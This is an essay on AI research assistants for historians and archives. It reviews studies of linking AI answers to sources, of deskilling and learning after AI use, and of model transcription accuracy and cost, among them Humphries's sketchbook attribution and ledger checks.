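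Readers also used the links in different ways. When reading their own medical notes, six people started with the summary and used the links to look up details. Five who felt more comfortable with such notes started with the note and used the summary to explain the difficult parts. An archive could serve both beginners and experienced historians with the same screen if it linked summaries to sources in this way.

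Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that an index into a document could discourage people from reading all of it. A wrong link could also make a false sentence look well supported. Medical experts checked 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly different in meaning, and 12 wrong.

Kambhamettu later worked on a longer path from answer to source. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, designed it for scientific questions.

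1. The reader clicks on a sentence in the answer, and the software splits it into single claims.
2. Coloured bars show how many passages support each claim and how many contradict it. The passages come from all the papers the answer cites, not only those cited for that sentence.
3. The reader opens a list of the passages.
4. A button opens the paper beside the answer, with the passage highlighted and a short explanation of how it bears on the claim.
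5. If the passage only reports somebody else's finding, the reader can often expand it to see extracts from the paper it cites.

The last step resembles Langlois and Seignobos's rule of tracing second-hand statements back to a witness.

Fifteen graduate and medical students tried this design and ChatDOC, an existing program that answers questions about a set of papers and links to passages in them. Each ten-minute session concerned one claim in an AI answer, which the students afterwards rewrote from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which program the students had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new design and 2.87 with ChatDOC. The claims were more specific and more accurate with the new design, but did not include significantly more evidence.

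With the new design, students opened a paper at a passage a median of 20 times in ten minutes. Six of them also looked at other parts of a paper, and one said, "[I] found myself reading the source itself". Of the eight revised claims that took account of evidence on both sides, students wrote six with the new design. They also recognised more of the evidence later, with 51.3% of answers correct compared with 17.3% without it. Kambhamettu and colleagues admit that this test was biased because they chose the items using their own interface.

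The researchers tested all the features together, so it isn't clear which ones helped. They also had to prepare the papers in advance and find some by hand, and the software is too slow for everyday use. The software draws only on papers that the answer cites, so it can't show readers a document that the assistant missed.

PaperTrail and Attribution Gradients both show evidence for single claims, but only one changed what people wrote. Although the studies measured different things, the difference in tasks probably matters more. The students had to review the evidence for a claim as if they would explain it to a colleague, so reading the sources was part of their task. The people at NASA had to finish a text, and reading the sources left them less time to do it. The students also didn't have to wait for the software to find the evidence. An archive should therefore expect these designs to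 help people who have already decided to check something, and should be less confident that they will help others.

### Designs with only indirect evidence

The two Kambhamettu studies tested people as they read sources. The case for listing documents first, quoting first, or asking for the user's own reading first is more indirect. These designs are plausible but so far unproven ways to increase source reading.

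An assistant can list documents before it writes anything, as HistoRAG does in its first phase. This would also help with Finn and Khosrowi's complaint that a single answer looks complete. Agarwal and Sen's experiment offers some support for listing documents first. People who saw a summary clicked on ordinary results 39.8% less often than people whose extension removed the summaries and left only a list of links. But the links-only group never received a summary at all. If an archival assistant showed a list and then an answer ten seconds later, users might learn to wait for the answer. HistoRAG avoids this by making historians choose articles first.

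An assistant can also quote the document before paraphrasing it, so that the reader sees some of the original words without clicking. Short extracts can lead people into documents. In the Attribution Gradients study, nine students opened one passage after another from the list to decide which were useful. But readers can also stop at the extracts. Everyone in the NASA study could bring up passages word for word, and at least one participant still read none of the papers.

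An assistant's choice of quotation can also leave out evidence the reader needs. In Setsuko S.'s diary entry about Saipan, the most quotable line is the patriotic ending, but a historian also needs the opening mention of the newspaper. When a document is this short, the assistant might as well show the whole paragraph.

An assistant could also show the page and ask the user for a sentence on what the writer claims before displaying its own summary. A summary that calls a factory owner's letter an apology may lead the user to read it as one, but a user who has already described the letter as a complaint will notice the discrepancy. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In its review of the research, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that they helped people judge AI advice more critically in earlier experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

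Those decisions mostly had a right answer, unlike the interpretation of a letter. The design also assumes that the user can read the document. A student in a seminar on German history can reasonably write a sentence about a German letter, but a family historian who knows no German needs the translation first. The design would make sense as a setting that a teacher or researcher turns on.

### Showing users how much they have handed over

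Maier and his co-authors tried to change people's behaviour without restricting the assistant. In their study, 704 UK adults practised on ten fraction arithmetic problems, then took a six-question test without help. Most had an AI assistant during practice, which explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when asked.

After each problem, participants in one group saw a short message generated from their own record. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and pointed out something about their understanding, but it did not tell them how much help to request. A second group earned points for each correct answer: 10 if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group received both the messages and the points, a fourth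 had the assistant with neither, and a fifth had no assistant.

The messages reduced requests for full answers and improved results on the test. People asked for the full answer on 18% of problems with the assistant alone and on 13% with the messages. On the test, they got 62% and 67% of the questions right, respectively, while people who had practised without an assistant got 65%. The odds ratios were 0.47 for requests and 1.51 for test results. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where the odds of something with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds of asking for a full answer on a given problem were therefore about half as high with the messages, which doesn't mean that people made half as many requests.

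These results are promising but uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios are 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, where a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Both results count as significant because Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to check only for improvement. Participants also took the test straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

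The points had no significant effect on full-answer requests or test results, but they made people use the assistant less overall. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since asking for an explanation can be a good way to learn. The points were symbolic, and money might have had a different effect. About the same proportion of people asked for at least one full answer with the messages (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%), but the messages seem to have interrupted the habit of asking for them. After requesting a full answer, people requested another on the next problem 56% of the time in the groups with messages and 70% in the groups without.

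An archival assistant could copy the idea. At the end of a session, it might report that the user had asked nine questions and had opened one of the fourteen documents the answers relied on. It could then list the sentences the user had copied from documents they hadn't opened.

It is unclear whether this would lead people to read more. In the fractions experiment, the software could detect when someone asked for a full answer. An archive's software can detect when someone opens a page, but not whether they read it, so users could improve their record just by clicking. It will also miss anyone who has already seen the original in the reading room. The experiment's participants also knew they would be tested. A doctoral student who must defend a thesis is in a similar position, but a visitor who wants to know when a grandfather came home from a prison camp is not, and might find the message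 insulting.

If an archive tries it, the message should describe what the user did without scolding them. The results also give some reason to avoid points or badges for opening documents, since people might respond by using the assistant less instead of reading more.

### The case against friction

Several of these designs add friction, which is anything that makes an action slightly harder, such as an extra click or a question the user has to answer first. The NASA researchers disliked PaperTrail's clutter and delays, even though most agreed with its purpose. Maier and his co-authors mention earlier research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them depend more on the system, and in which students got around the restrictions when they could.

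Workarounds would be a particular problem for archives. A visitor who loses patience with an archive's assistant can ask a general chatbot the same question. If that chatbot has no access to the archive's documents, the visitor will end up further from the primary sources than if the archive's assistant had given a quick answer.

Readers may tolerate a little friction, however. In the fractions experiment, participants had to ask explicitly for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of the group with only the assistant ever did. Maier and his co-authors contrast this with an earlier study in which 61% of participants reported using an assistant mainly to get answers, but the comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is more encouraging because summaries made people no more satisfied, so a search page that makes people open the results themselves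 need not annoy them.

How much friction is worthwhile also depends on what the reader plans to do with the answer. Someone who only wants to know whether an archive holds a ship's log should get the answer at once. Someone who copies a sentence into their notes or exports a citation is about to rely on the answer, so the assistant could then open the document at the relevant passage and ask whether the passage supports the sentence. The two Kambhamettu studies support opening the document at the passage, but doing it at this moment is only a plausible idea. A reader in a hurry could dismiss the question, but the exported citation should then include the words "not compared with the original".

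## Does relying on an assistant weaken research skill?

A researcher who exports a citation marked "not compared with the original" can still check it against the original later, but a student who skips that check throughout a degree may graduate without knowing how to do it. Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. People offloaded work to notes and calculators long before AI, but an AI research assistant can take over the reading and checking that would otherwise build or maintain their research skills.

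People use the word "deskilling" for three different effects, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Losing a skill.** A historian who used to read nineteenth-century handwriting easily finds, after years of machine transcription, that she can't any more. This is deskilling in the strict sense. To detect it, researchers have to test skilled people without the tool before they start using it and again some time after they stop.
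2. **Never acquiring it.** A student lets software do the transcribing from the first week and never learns the handwriting. Here researchers need to compare beginners who learn with the tool and beginners who learn without it, then test both groups unaided.
3. **A temporary dip.** A volunteer transcribes badly in the hour after the software crashes, because he is annoyed or has got used to help, but does fine the next morning. Only a later test can distinguish this from a lasting loss.

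### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The most direct evidence that professionals lose a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the software on or off depending on the date, so their doctors still did many examinations without it.

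The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

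The study is observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with the software, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would make adenomas rarer, but more of them were men, which would make adenomas more common. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the team did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

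A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The trial measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

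This doesn't rule out deskilling. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and about 17 months passed on average between their first and last phases, so normal improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of timing. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last measurement, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move across the screen less when the software is on. If the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the software's marker, they would have missed more adenomas on days without it, but this effect might have been temporary and faded once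 they stopped using the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still weak.

### Developers who did not learn the new library

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In an Anthropic experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that could write the full solutions, and the other half worked alone. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

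The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is 15% of 27. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the chatbot.

The gap between developers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The gap was narrowest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done. This breakdown was exploratory, but it makes sense that people learn less about the work a tool does for them.

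Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Four people who left all the coding to the chatbot finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the chatbot write the code and then asked it how the code worked scored 86%. Four who kept asking it to correct or check their code scored 24% and were the slowest, at 31 minutes.

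These groups are far too small to rank. People also chose how they worked, and someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what either group remembered a week later.

### Worse results minutes after the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each one, some participants worked with an AI assistant for about ten minutes, then had to continue without it.

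The experiment closest to historical research tested reading comprehension. Participants answered questions about short texts from SAT practice material. One group had an assistant running GPT-5 for the first five questions, then both groups answered three more without it. The researchers analysed the results of 168 people. Those who had used the assistant got 76% of the last three questions right, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. An answer within five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the text that quickly.

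Liu and colleagues may be right to conclude that AI makes people less persistent, but their participants had little reason to persist. In the fractions experiments, which used similar instructions, the researchers told participants that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool may well rush through the last questions of a 13-minute online task. The people without AI had also practised alone on five questions, with general test-taking tips beside them. The 13-point gap could therefore reflect both a temporary dip in effort and the effect of missed practice.

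The other two experiments used fraction problems. In the first, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, and those who had not solved 73%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while those with AI could pass by copying answers. The researchers corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 16 points to 6 (71% and 77%).

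In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group without AI. All of them had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so asking for answers may have done the harm. But the 37 people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, far more than the group without AI. Neither of these groups had used AI, so much of the difference between them must come from what kind of person ignores an assistant. Similar differences could exist between the people who wanted answers and those who wanted hints.

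In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people, in three sessions two weeks apart, to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points while they were using it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at detecting fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

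MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* is wrong to describe this as a decline from before the study started, because participants had already used the chatbot when they took the first of these tests. The scores from the beginning of each session better measure what people could do alone. They fell by 6.8 points over the month, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is therefore evidence that people do worse straight after using AI and fail to improve with practice, but not evidence of a lasting loss.

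Even the dip is uncertain, because the study had no group that judged news for a month without AI. Participants may have become tired or bored by the third session. Of the 105 who started, 28 dropped out, and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They all received a short introductory text and could use the web. The researchers randomly allowed about half to use AI as well, and left ChatGPT open on their computers. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote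 a second essay, again unaided.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. This is 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three quarters of the gain remained. Only about two thirds of them had used the ChatGPT account, and Contractor and Reyes estimate a first-test gain of 10 points for students who used AI because they were allowed to.

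The AI group's first essays were hardly better, even though the students could use AI to write them. Their second essays, written without AI, were clearer and more relevant to the question. They also scored higher for accuracy and use of evidence, but those differences could be due to chance.

One likely reason for the gains is that students with AI used their time differently. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Students without AI reported spending 44.5% of that time reading and searching, and AI raised this share by 4.4 percentage points. Students with AI spent less time drafting and organising text, and they enjoyed the task more.

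Contractor and Reyes then used a language model to classify the students' conversations with ChatGPT. They call it augmentation when a student works with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, and automation when the AI does the work, mainly by drafting the essay. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 49% only augmented and 32% only automated. The rest did both or went off topic.

When they could use AI, the automation users wrote essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI. A week later, when they couldn't use it, that advantage had disappeared. On the second test, the augmentation users were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the group without AI and the automation users 0.19 ahead. The researchers conclude that explanation produces lasting learning and drafting doesn't. Their data only partly support this, because the two test results are close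 together, neither is statistically significant by the usual standard, and students chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT. Still, even the students who had it write for them did not score worse than students without AI.

There are other reasons for caution. Students in the AI group were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of the first gain. Students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. The experiment fixed how long students could work and gave them little else to do with the time. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes might stop there. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI will increase learning.

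Their result is broadly consistent with other experiments, however. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. They also cite two studies that measured what people still knew later, one after a day and the other after a week, and both found gains of 0.41. But the estimates vary widely. High school students who practised mathematics with plain GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam, whereas an AI tutor that worked from the course text raised exam results by 0.34.

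### Why the results differ

| Study | People and task | When they worked unaided | Effect it mainly tests | Result after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors finding adenomas | On days without AI, while still using it on others | Losing a skill, or a temporary dip | 6 points lower |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Doctors of mixed experience finding polyps | After giving up the AI | Losing a skill | No significant change |
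| Shen and Tamkin | Developers learning a new library | Straight after | Never acquiring a skill | 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
| Liu and colleagues | Adults answering questions about texts | Straight after | A temporary dip | 13 points lower |
| Rani and colleagues | Adults judging news | Straight after, and at the start of each session | A temporary dip | 15.3 points lower over the month straight after; no significant change at the start |
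| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates learning about a technology | Straight after, and a week later | Never acquiring a skill | 6.7 points higher, then 5.1 |

Shen and Tamkin's developers and Contractor and Reyes's students make the most useful comparison, because both groups were learning something new with a chatbot running GPT-4o. The developers learned to find errors by making them, and the chatbot prevented many of those errors. The students learned facts and concepts mainly by reading, and the chatbot reduced the amount they had to write, which left more time to read. A tool seems to do the most harm when it takes over the part of the work that teaches the skill or knowledge being tested.

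The effect also depends on the user's experience. In Norway, the software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but not the experienced ones. Beginners have more to learn from an explanation, but answers that replace practice can also do them more harm. Experts risk losing only skills they already have, and a few months may be too short for those skills to fade much.

The assistant's default behaviour is another likely cause. In their fractions experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the assistant the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. In the fractions experiment that tested feedback messages, Maier and his co-authors used an assistant that explained the method first, and people who practised with it did almost as well on the test as people who practised alone.

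Rani and colleagues report that people judged fake news better after a discussion in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, and worse after one in which it asked how confident they were. But they compared many such strategies, and a few would look important by chance. Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people learn to judge the truth themselves better from an AI that asks questions than from one that tells them the answer. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign people to the two kinds of chatbot.

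Defaults can't explain everything, since Contractor and Reyes's students had ordinary ChatGPT and still learned more. Those students knew they would be tested, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Unlike Liu and colleagues' participants, they had a reason to ask for explanations.

The studies also measure different things at different times. Most of the harm appears in tests taken immediately after AI use, and of the studies in the table, only Contractor and Reyes's tested learning after a week's delay. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies of AI have not established a persistent decline after people lose the assistance. This is only weakly reassuring, because hardly anyone has tested for such a decline over a long enough period.

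Newer assistants could make the problem worse. Shen and Tamkin believe that writing questions to a chatbot makes people think about the task, and that people would learn even less when using an agent that needs few instructions. A deep research agent that turns one question into a finished report requires less of its user than any assistant in these experiments.

### How much of this applies to source criticism?

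None of these studies tested history students or archive users on historical documents, so they can suggest what to look for but can't show whether an archival assistant weakens source criticism.

Source criticism combines several skills, and AI may affect them differently. One is putting a document in its time and circumstances, which requires background knowledge. A student reading Setsuko S.'s diary needs to know how news of Saipan reached Japan, and an assistant could explain this in a minute. Contractor and Reyes's results are encouraging here, because their students were learning the basics of an unfamiliar subject.

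A historian also has to notice things that nobody has pointed out, such as a change of ink or a remark about what the peasants ate. This is a little like looking for an adenoma without a marker on the screen. If the Polish doctors did come to rely on the marker, a historian might start to skim whatever the assistant hasn't highlighted. The comparison is loose because the doctors knew what they were looking for, whereas historians often don't know until they see it.

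The material in Liu and colleagues' reading experiment is closer to what historians work with, but the questions are not. Each SAT question has one right answer, which readers can work out from the text alone. They don't have to ask who wrote the text, why, or whether it is a forgery, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a reader could recognize a forgery such as the Donation of Constantine.

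Judging whether a news item is genuine resembles external criticism. In Rani and colleagues' study, the chatbot did the searching, so one participant reported being "fairly passive in this process." An assistant that always does the lateral reading gives its users no practice in the skill that served Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers well. But many people wouldn't have looked anything up without the chatbot, so they had no habit of checking for it to weaken.

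The habit of checking the source first may matter more than any single piece of knowledge. Years of training had presumably made it automatic for the historians in Wineburg's study, and ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to undo it. The high school students usually didn't check, so the more serious risk for them is that they never acquire the habit. An assistant that always displays the author and date might teach students to expect that information, or it might teach them to leave the checking to the assistant, but both possibilities are guesses.

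A direct test would not be very difficult. A history department could randomly divide the students in a first-year course into three groups for a term. One would work without AI, another with an assistant that answers questions about documents, and the third with an assistant that asks for the student's own reading first. All the students would get an unfamiliar packet of documents before the course, on the day the assistants were withdrawn, and two months later. The department would count how often they checked the author, compared documents and noticed a planted contradiction. A drop among students who had used an assistant would matter far less if it had disappeared by the final test.

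### What transcription and close reading are thought to teach

The case for practising these skills rests on historians' experience and on reasoning about what the work involves, not on experiments like those above.

Someone who copies out a letter by hand has to decide what every word is, including unfamiliar names and phrases that don't fit, which a reader of a clean transcription can skip. They also learn how the writer forms each character, which helps them tell a D from an S in a name and perhaps notice when someone else has added a line.

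Researchers learn what is normal by reading many similar documents. A student who has read two hundred prison entries knows which phrases the clerks always used, so an unusual one stands out. Valla could object to the word "satraps" in the Donation of Constantine only because he had read enough genuine Latin to know it didn't belong there.

Slow reading also teaches researchers about the people in the documents. If a model had transcribed and summarised all the Curtis family's letters for Blevins, he could have used many more of them, but he might not have known that the "Etta" in the baby's name was Henrietta. He could have asked the assistant who Etta was, but only if he had thought the name worth asking about.

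The strongest practical argument is that only a person who can read the page will notice when a model has left out a note in the margin, as the one in Sanjurjo's project sometimes did. Shen and Tamkin make the same argument about programmers, who need to understand code to supervise an AI that writes it. If archives train a generation of researchers who can read only the transcriptions, those researchers will have to trust the software where historians most need to correct it.

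Still, not everyone needs to transcribe everything. Historians have long worked from printed editions without copying out the manuscripts, and a family historian who wants one baptism record doesn't need a course in old handwriting. Even for specialists, the two-hundredth page of a register probably teaches less than the tenth. A sensible course might have students transcribe the first twenty pages themselves, then compare their versions with the machine's and with the images. They would find their own mistakes as well as the software's, and Shen and Tamkin's developers seem to have learned the most from finding and fixing errors.

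## How much work does an assistant save, and when is the saving worth its cost?

A working historian can have thousands of pages to transcribe, far more than the twenty that may be good practice for a student. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, has produced some of the strongest evidence that an assistant can now do much of this work. In autumn 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, he tested it on two of his own problems, an anonymous sketchbook and a merchant's ledger.

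### The anonymous sketchbook

Humphries came across the sketchbook in 2022, while going through the catalogue of Yale's Beinecke Library. An unknown traveller had kept it on a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours, but the only writing is short captions, and the artist dated only three of the pictures. Humphries spent many hours trying to identify the artist. He then gave the problem to the model, though he thought it was impossible to solve, and had a name in 22 minutes.

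Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) summarises how the identification worked.

1. The model found an entry for 6 June 1808 in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. It recorded that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, was leaving for the interior.
2. Chabot's route and dates fitted the sketchbook.
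3. In a footnote to a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul, the model found a reference to a diary Chabot had kept on the journey. The diary was on microfilm, and the model predicted that it would confirm the identification.
4. Humphries ordered copies and compared them with the sketchbook. The handwriting, dates and places matched. On 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had reached Fort St Joseph and "made a sketch", and the view he described is in the sketchbook.

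The 22 minutes cover only the first three steps. Until Humphries had read the diary, Chabot was only a good candidate, since thousands of people had travelled the same route. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary, so its user would have had the right name with no way to confirm it. The most valuable part of GPT-6.2 Astra's answer was therefore its reference to the diary, a primary source that a person could read. The reference also made more work for historians, since the diary has about 162 handwritten pages on life in Canada.

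Humphries at first thought it unlikely that a human could have done the same, but his follow-up, *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), reports that two had. Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, wrote to tell him that he and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while working on an exhibition. Zettek had later found the diary too. They had published nothing, so the model couldn't have copied their answer from the web.

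Humphries argues that the model did typical historical work, because a professional historian had been working on the same problem. This is convincing for attribution, but attribution problems are unusual in that one document can sometimes settle them, whereas a diary could not settle a broader question such as why the fur trade declined.

The case shows that a current model can form a good hypothesis and find the evidence to test it, but we can't tell from one success how often this happens. The maker of another sketchbook might have left no trace in a published diary or a thesis. Comparing 22 minutes with several years doesn't give the time saved, because Zettek was also helping to run a museum, and the 22 minutes don't include ordering and reading the microfilm.

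### Wider tests of historical research

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, can measure how often an assistant succeeds. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces HistBench, a benchmark of 414 history questions in 29 languages. Some require a fact from a primary source, and others require an interpretation of a manuscript or image. GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly. HistAgent, a system that gave GPT-4o tools for transcription, translation and archive searches, answered 28.5% correctly on the first attempt and 36.5% when allowed two attempts.

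The gain from the tools is still informative, but the scores are a poor guide to what an assistant can do now. The University of Basel's RISE team runs a separate benchmark of 13 tasks with humanities documents, such as reading index cards and extracting names from minutes. On it, GPT-4o averages 61.9 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra averages 90.0. These tasks mostly involve reading documents rather than reasoning from them, so GPT-6.2 Astra might not do as well on HistBench.

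Older benchmarks also disagree with one another. In *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*, Piotr Jaskulski of the Polish Academy of Sciences' history institute (IH PAN) notes that by late 2024 the best models correctly answered over 90% of the history questions in a general knowledge test. On questions drawn from a database of world history, models scored 33% to 46%, and did worse on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. The general test mostly covers the United States, Europe and the broad outlines of world history, so a historian of Samoa should not rely on a model's score on it. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five benchmarks and describes the same conflict, with expert-level results on some and dramatic failures of historical reasoning on others.

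### Checking a ledger with its own arithmetic

Humphries's other problem was the daybook of Shipboy & Henry, a merchant's record of daily transactions. He gave GPT-6.2 Astra an existing 8,002-row transcription and 353 page images, and asked it to find and correct mistakes. The model used the sums in the daybook to do this, and finished in a few hours. Two earlier models had done the job less thoroughly.

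Suppose a row records 7 yards of cloth at 3 shillings and 4 pence a yard, for a total of £1 3s 4d. There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound, so the price is 40 pence and the total should be 280 pence, which is £1 3s 4d. If the transcription gave the price as 3s 9d, the total would come to £1 6s 3d. That wouldn't match the recorded total, so the model would look at the image again.

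This is an excellent check on numbers, but it can't reveal that a customer called "Selia" was really Delia. It could also lead a model to correct the clerk's own mistakes. If the clerk added up a column wrongly, the page contains the wrong total, and a historian of bookkeeping might want that total. The corrected figure should go in a separate field, as reconstructions do in the Havana prison database.

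### How accurate is machine transcription?

Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by character error rate and word error rate, the shares of characters and words that differ from a correct version. The word error rate is normally higher because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025), Humphries reports that he and Lianne Leddy tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, totaling about 10,000 words. The model got 1.67% of characters and 4.42% of words wrong, at about one US cent per page. Excluding differences in punctuation and capitalization, and other ambiguous cases, the word error rate was 1.33%. Eighteen months earlier, Gemini 1.5 had got about one word in five wrong. For comparison, Humphries cites a 1980s study in which experienced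 typists got 0.95% of characters wrong when copying typed text, which is much easier to read.

Humphries later reduced the errors further by comparing models (*When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of the documents contained 139 errors, not counting punctuation and capitals. Two other models transcribed the same pages, and software marked all 374 places where either of them differed from Gemini 3 Pro. A person then checked those places, about 4% of the text, against the images and found 106 of the 139 errors (76%).

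In the other 33 cases, all three models made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to mark. About a third were corrections to old spelling, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss". Three were wrong dates or numbers, and five were small deletions. Humphries regards these remaining errors as insignificant, and for a searchable archive he is surely right, but a wrong date could matter to someone studying that letter. He could count the 33 errors only because he already had a correct transcription, which a historian with a new document doesn't have.

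Results on other documents vary widely. In October 2026, the best scores on RISE's benchmark were 99.1 for advertisements in Fraktur, an old German typeface, and 88.4 for fifteenth-century German handwriting. The best score for company lists was only 61.2, although these are printed pages from the twentieth century. Their layout may well be what makes them difficult. On *WildHandBench* (2026), a test with difficult handwritten text, tables and formulas, the best of 18 models scored 71.85%.

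The mistakes also tend to look plausible. *A Free Lunch?* (2026) warns that generative models can produce words from their knowledge of the language without any visual evidence on the page. "Moose" is a harmless example. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) mentions the opposite fault, over-historicisation, in tests on eighteenth-century Russian, where models made the text look more archaic than it was. A reader who skims the transcription will miss both kinds of error because they look right for the period.

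### What the price leaves out

The clearest figures on cost come from digitising a printed source. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) digitised the 1912 and 1921 editions of a register of American doctors. A firm had already transcribed both by hand for €14.70 a page, with two people typing every entry and a third settling the differences. Processing a page with commercial text recognition and a Gemini model cost about €0.03. For the 1,233 pages of the 1921 edition that the typists covered, the total is about €18,100 by hand and €37 by machine.

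The machine's price excludes engineering and review, but it leaves a lot of money for both. If a checker earns €30 an hour, the €14.67 saved on each page would pay for 29 minutes of checking. A page has roughly 118 entries, so the checker could spend 15 seconds on each before using up the saving. That is enough time to compare a name and a few dates with the image, but not to decipher a bad scan.

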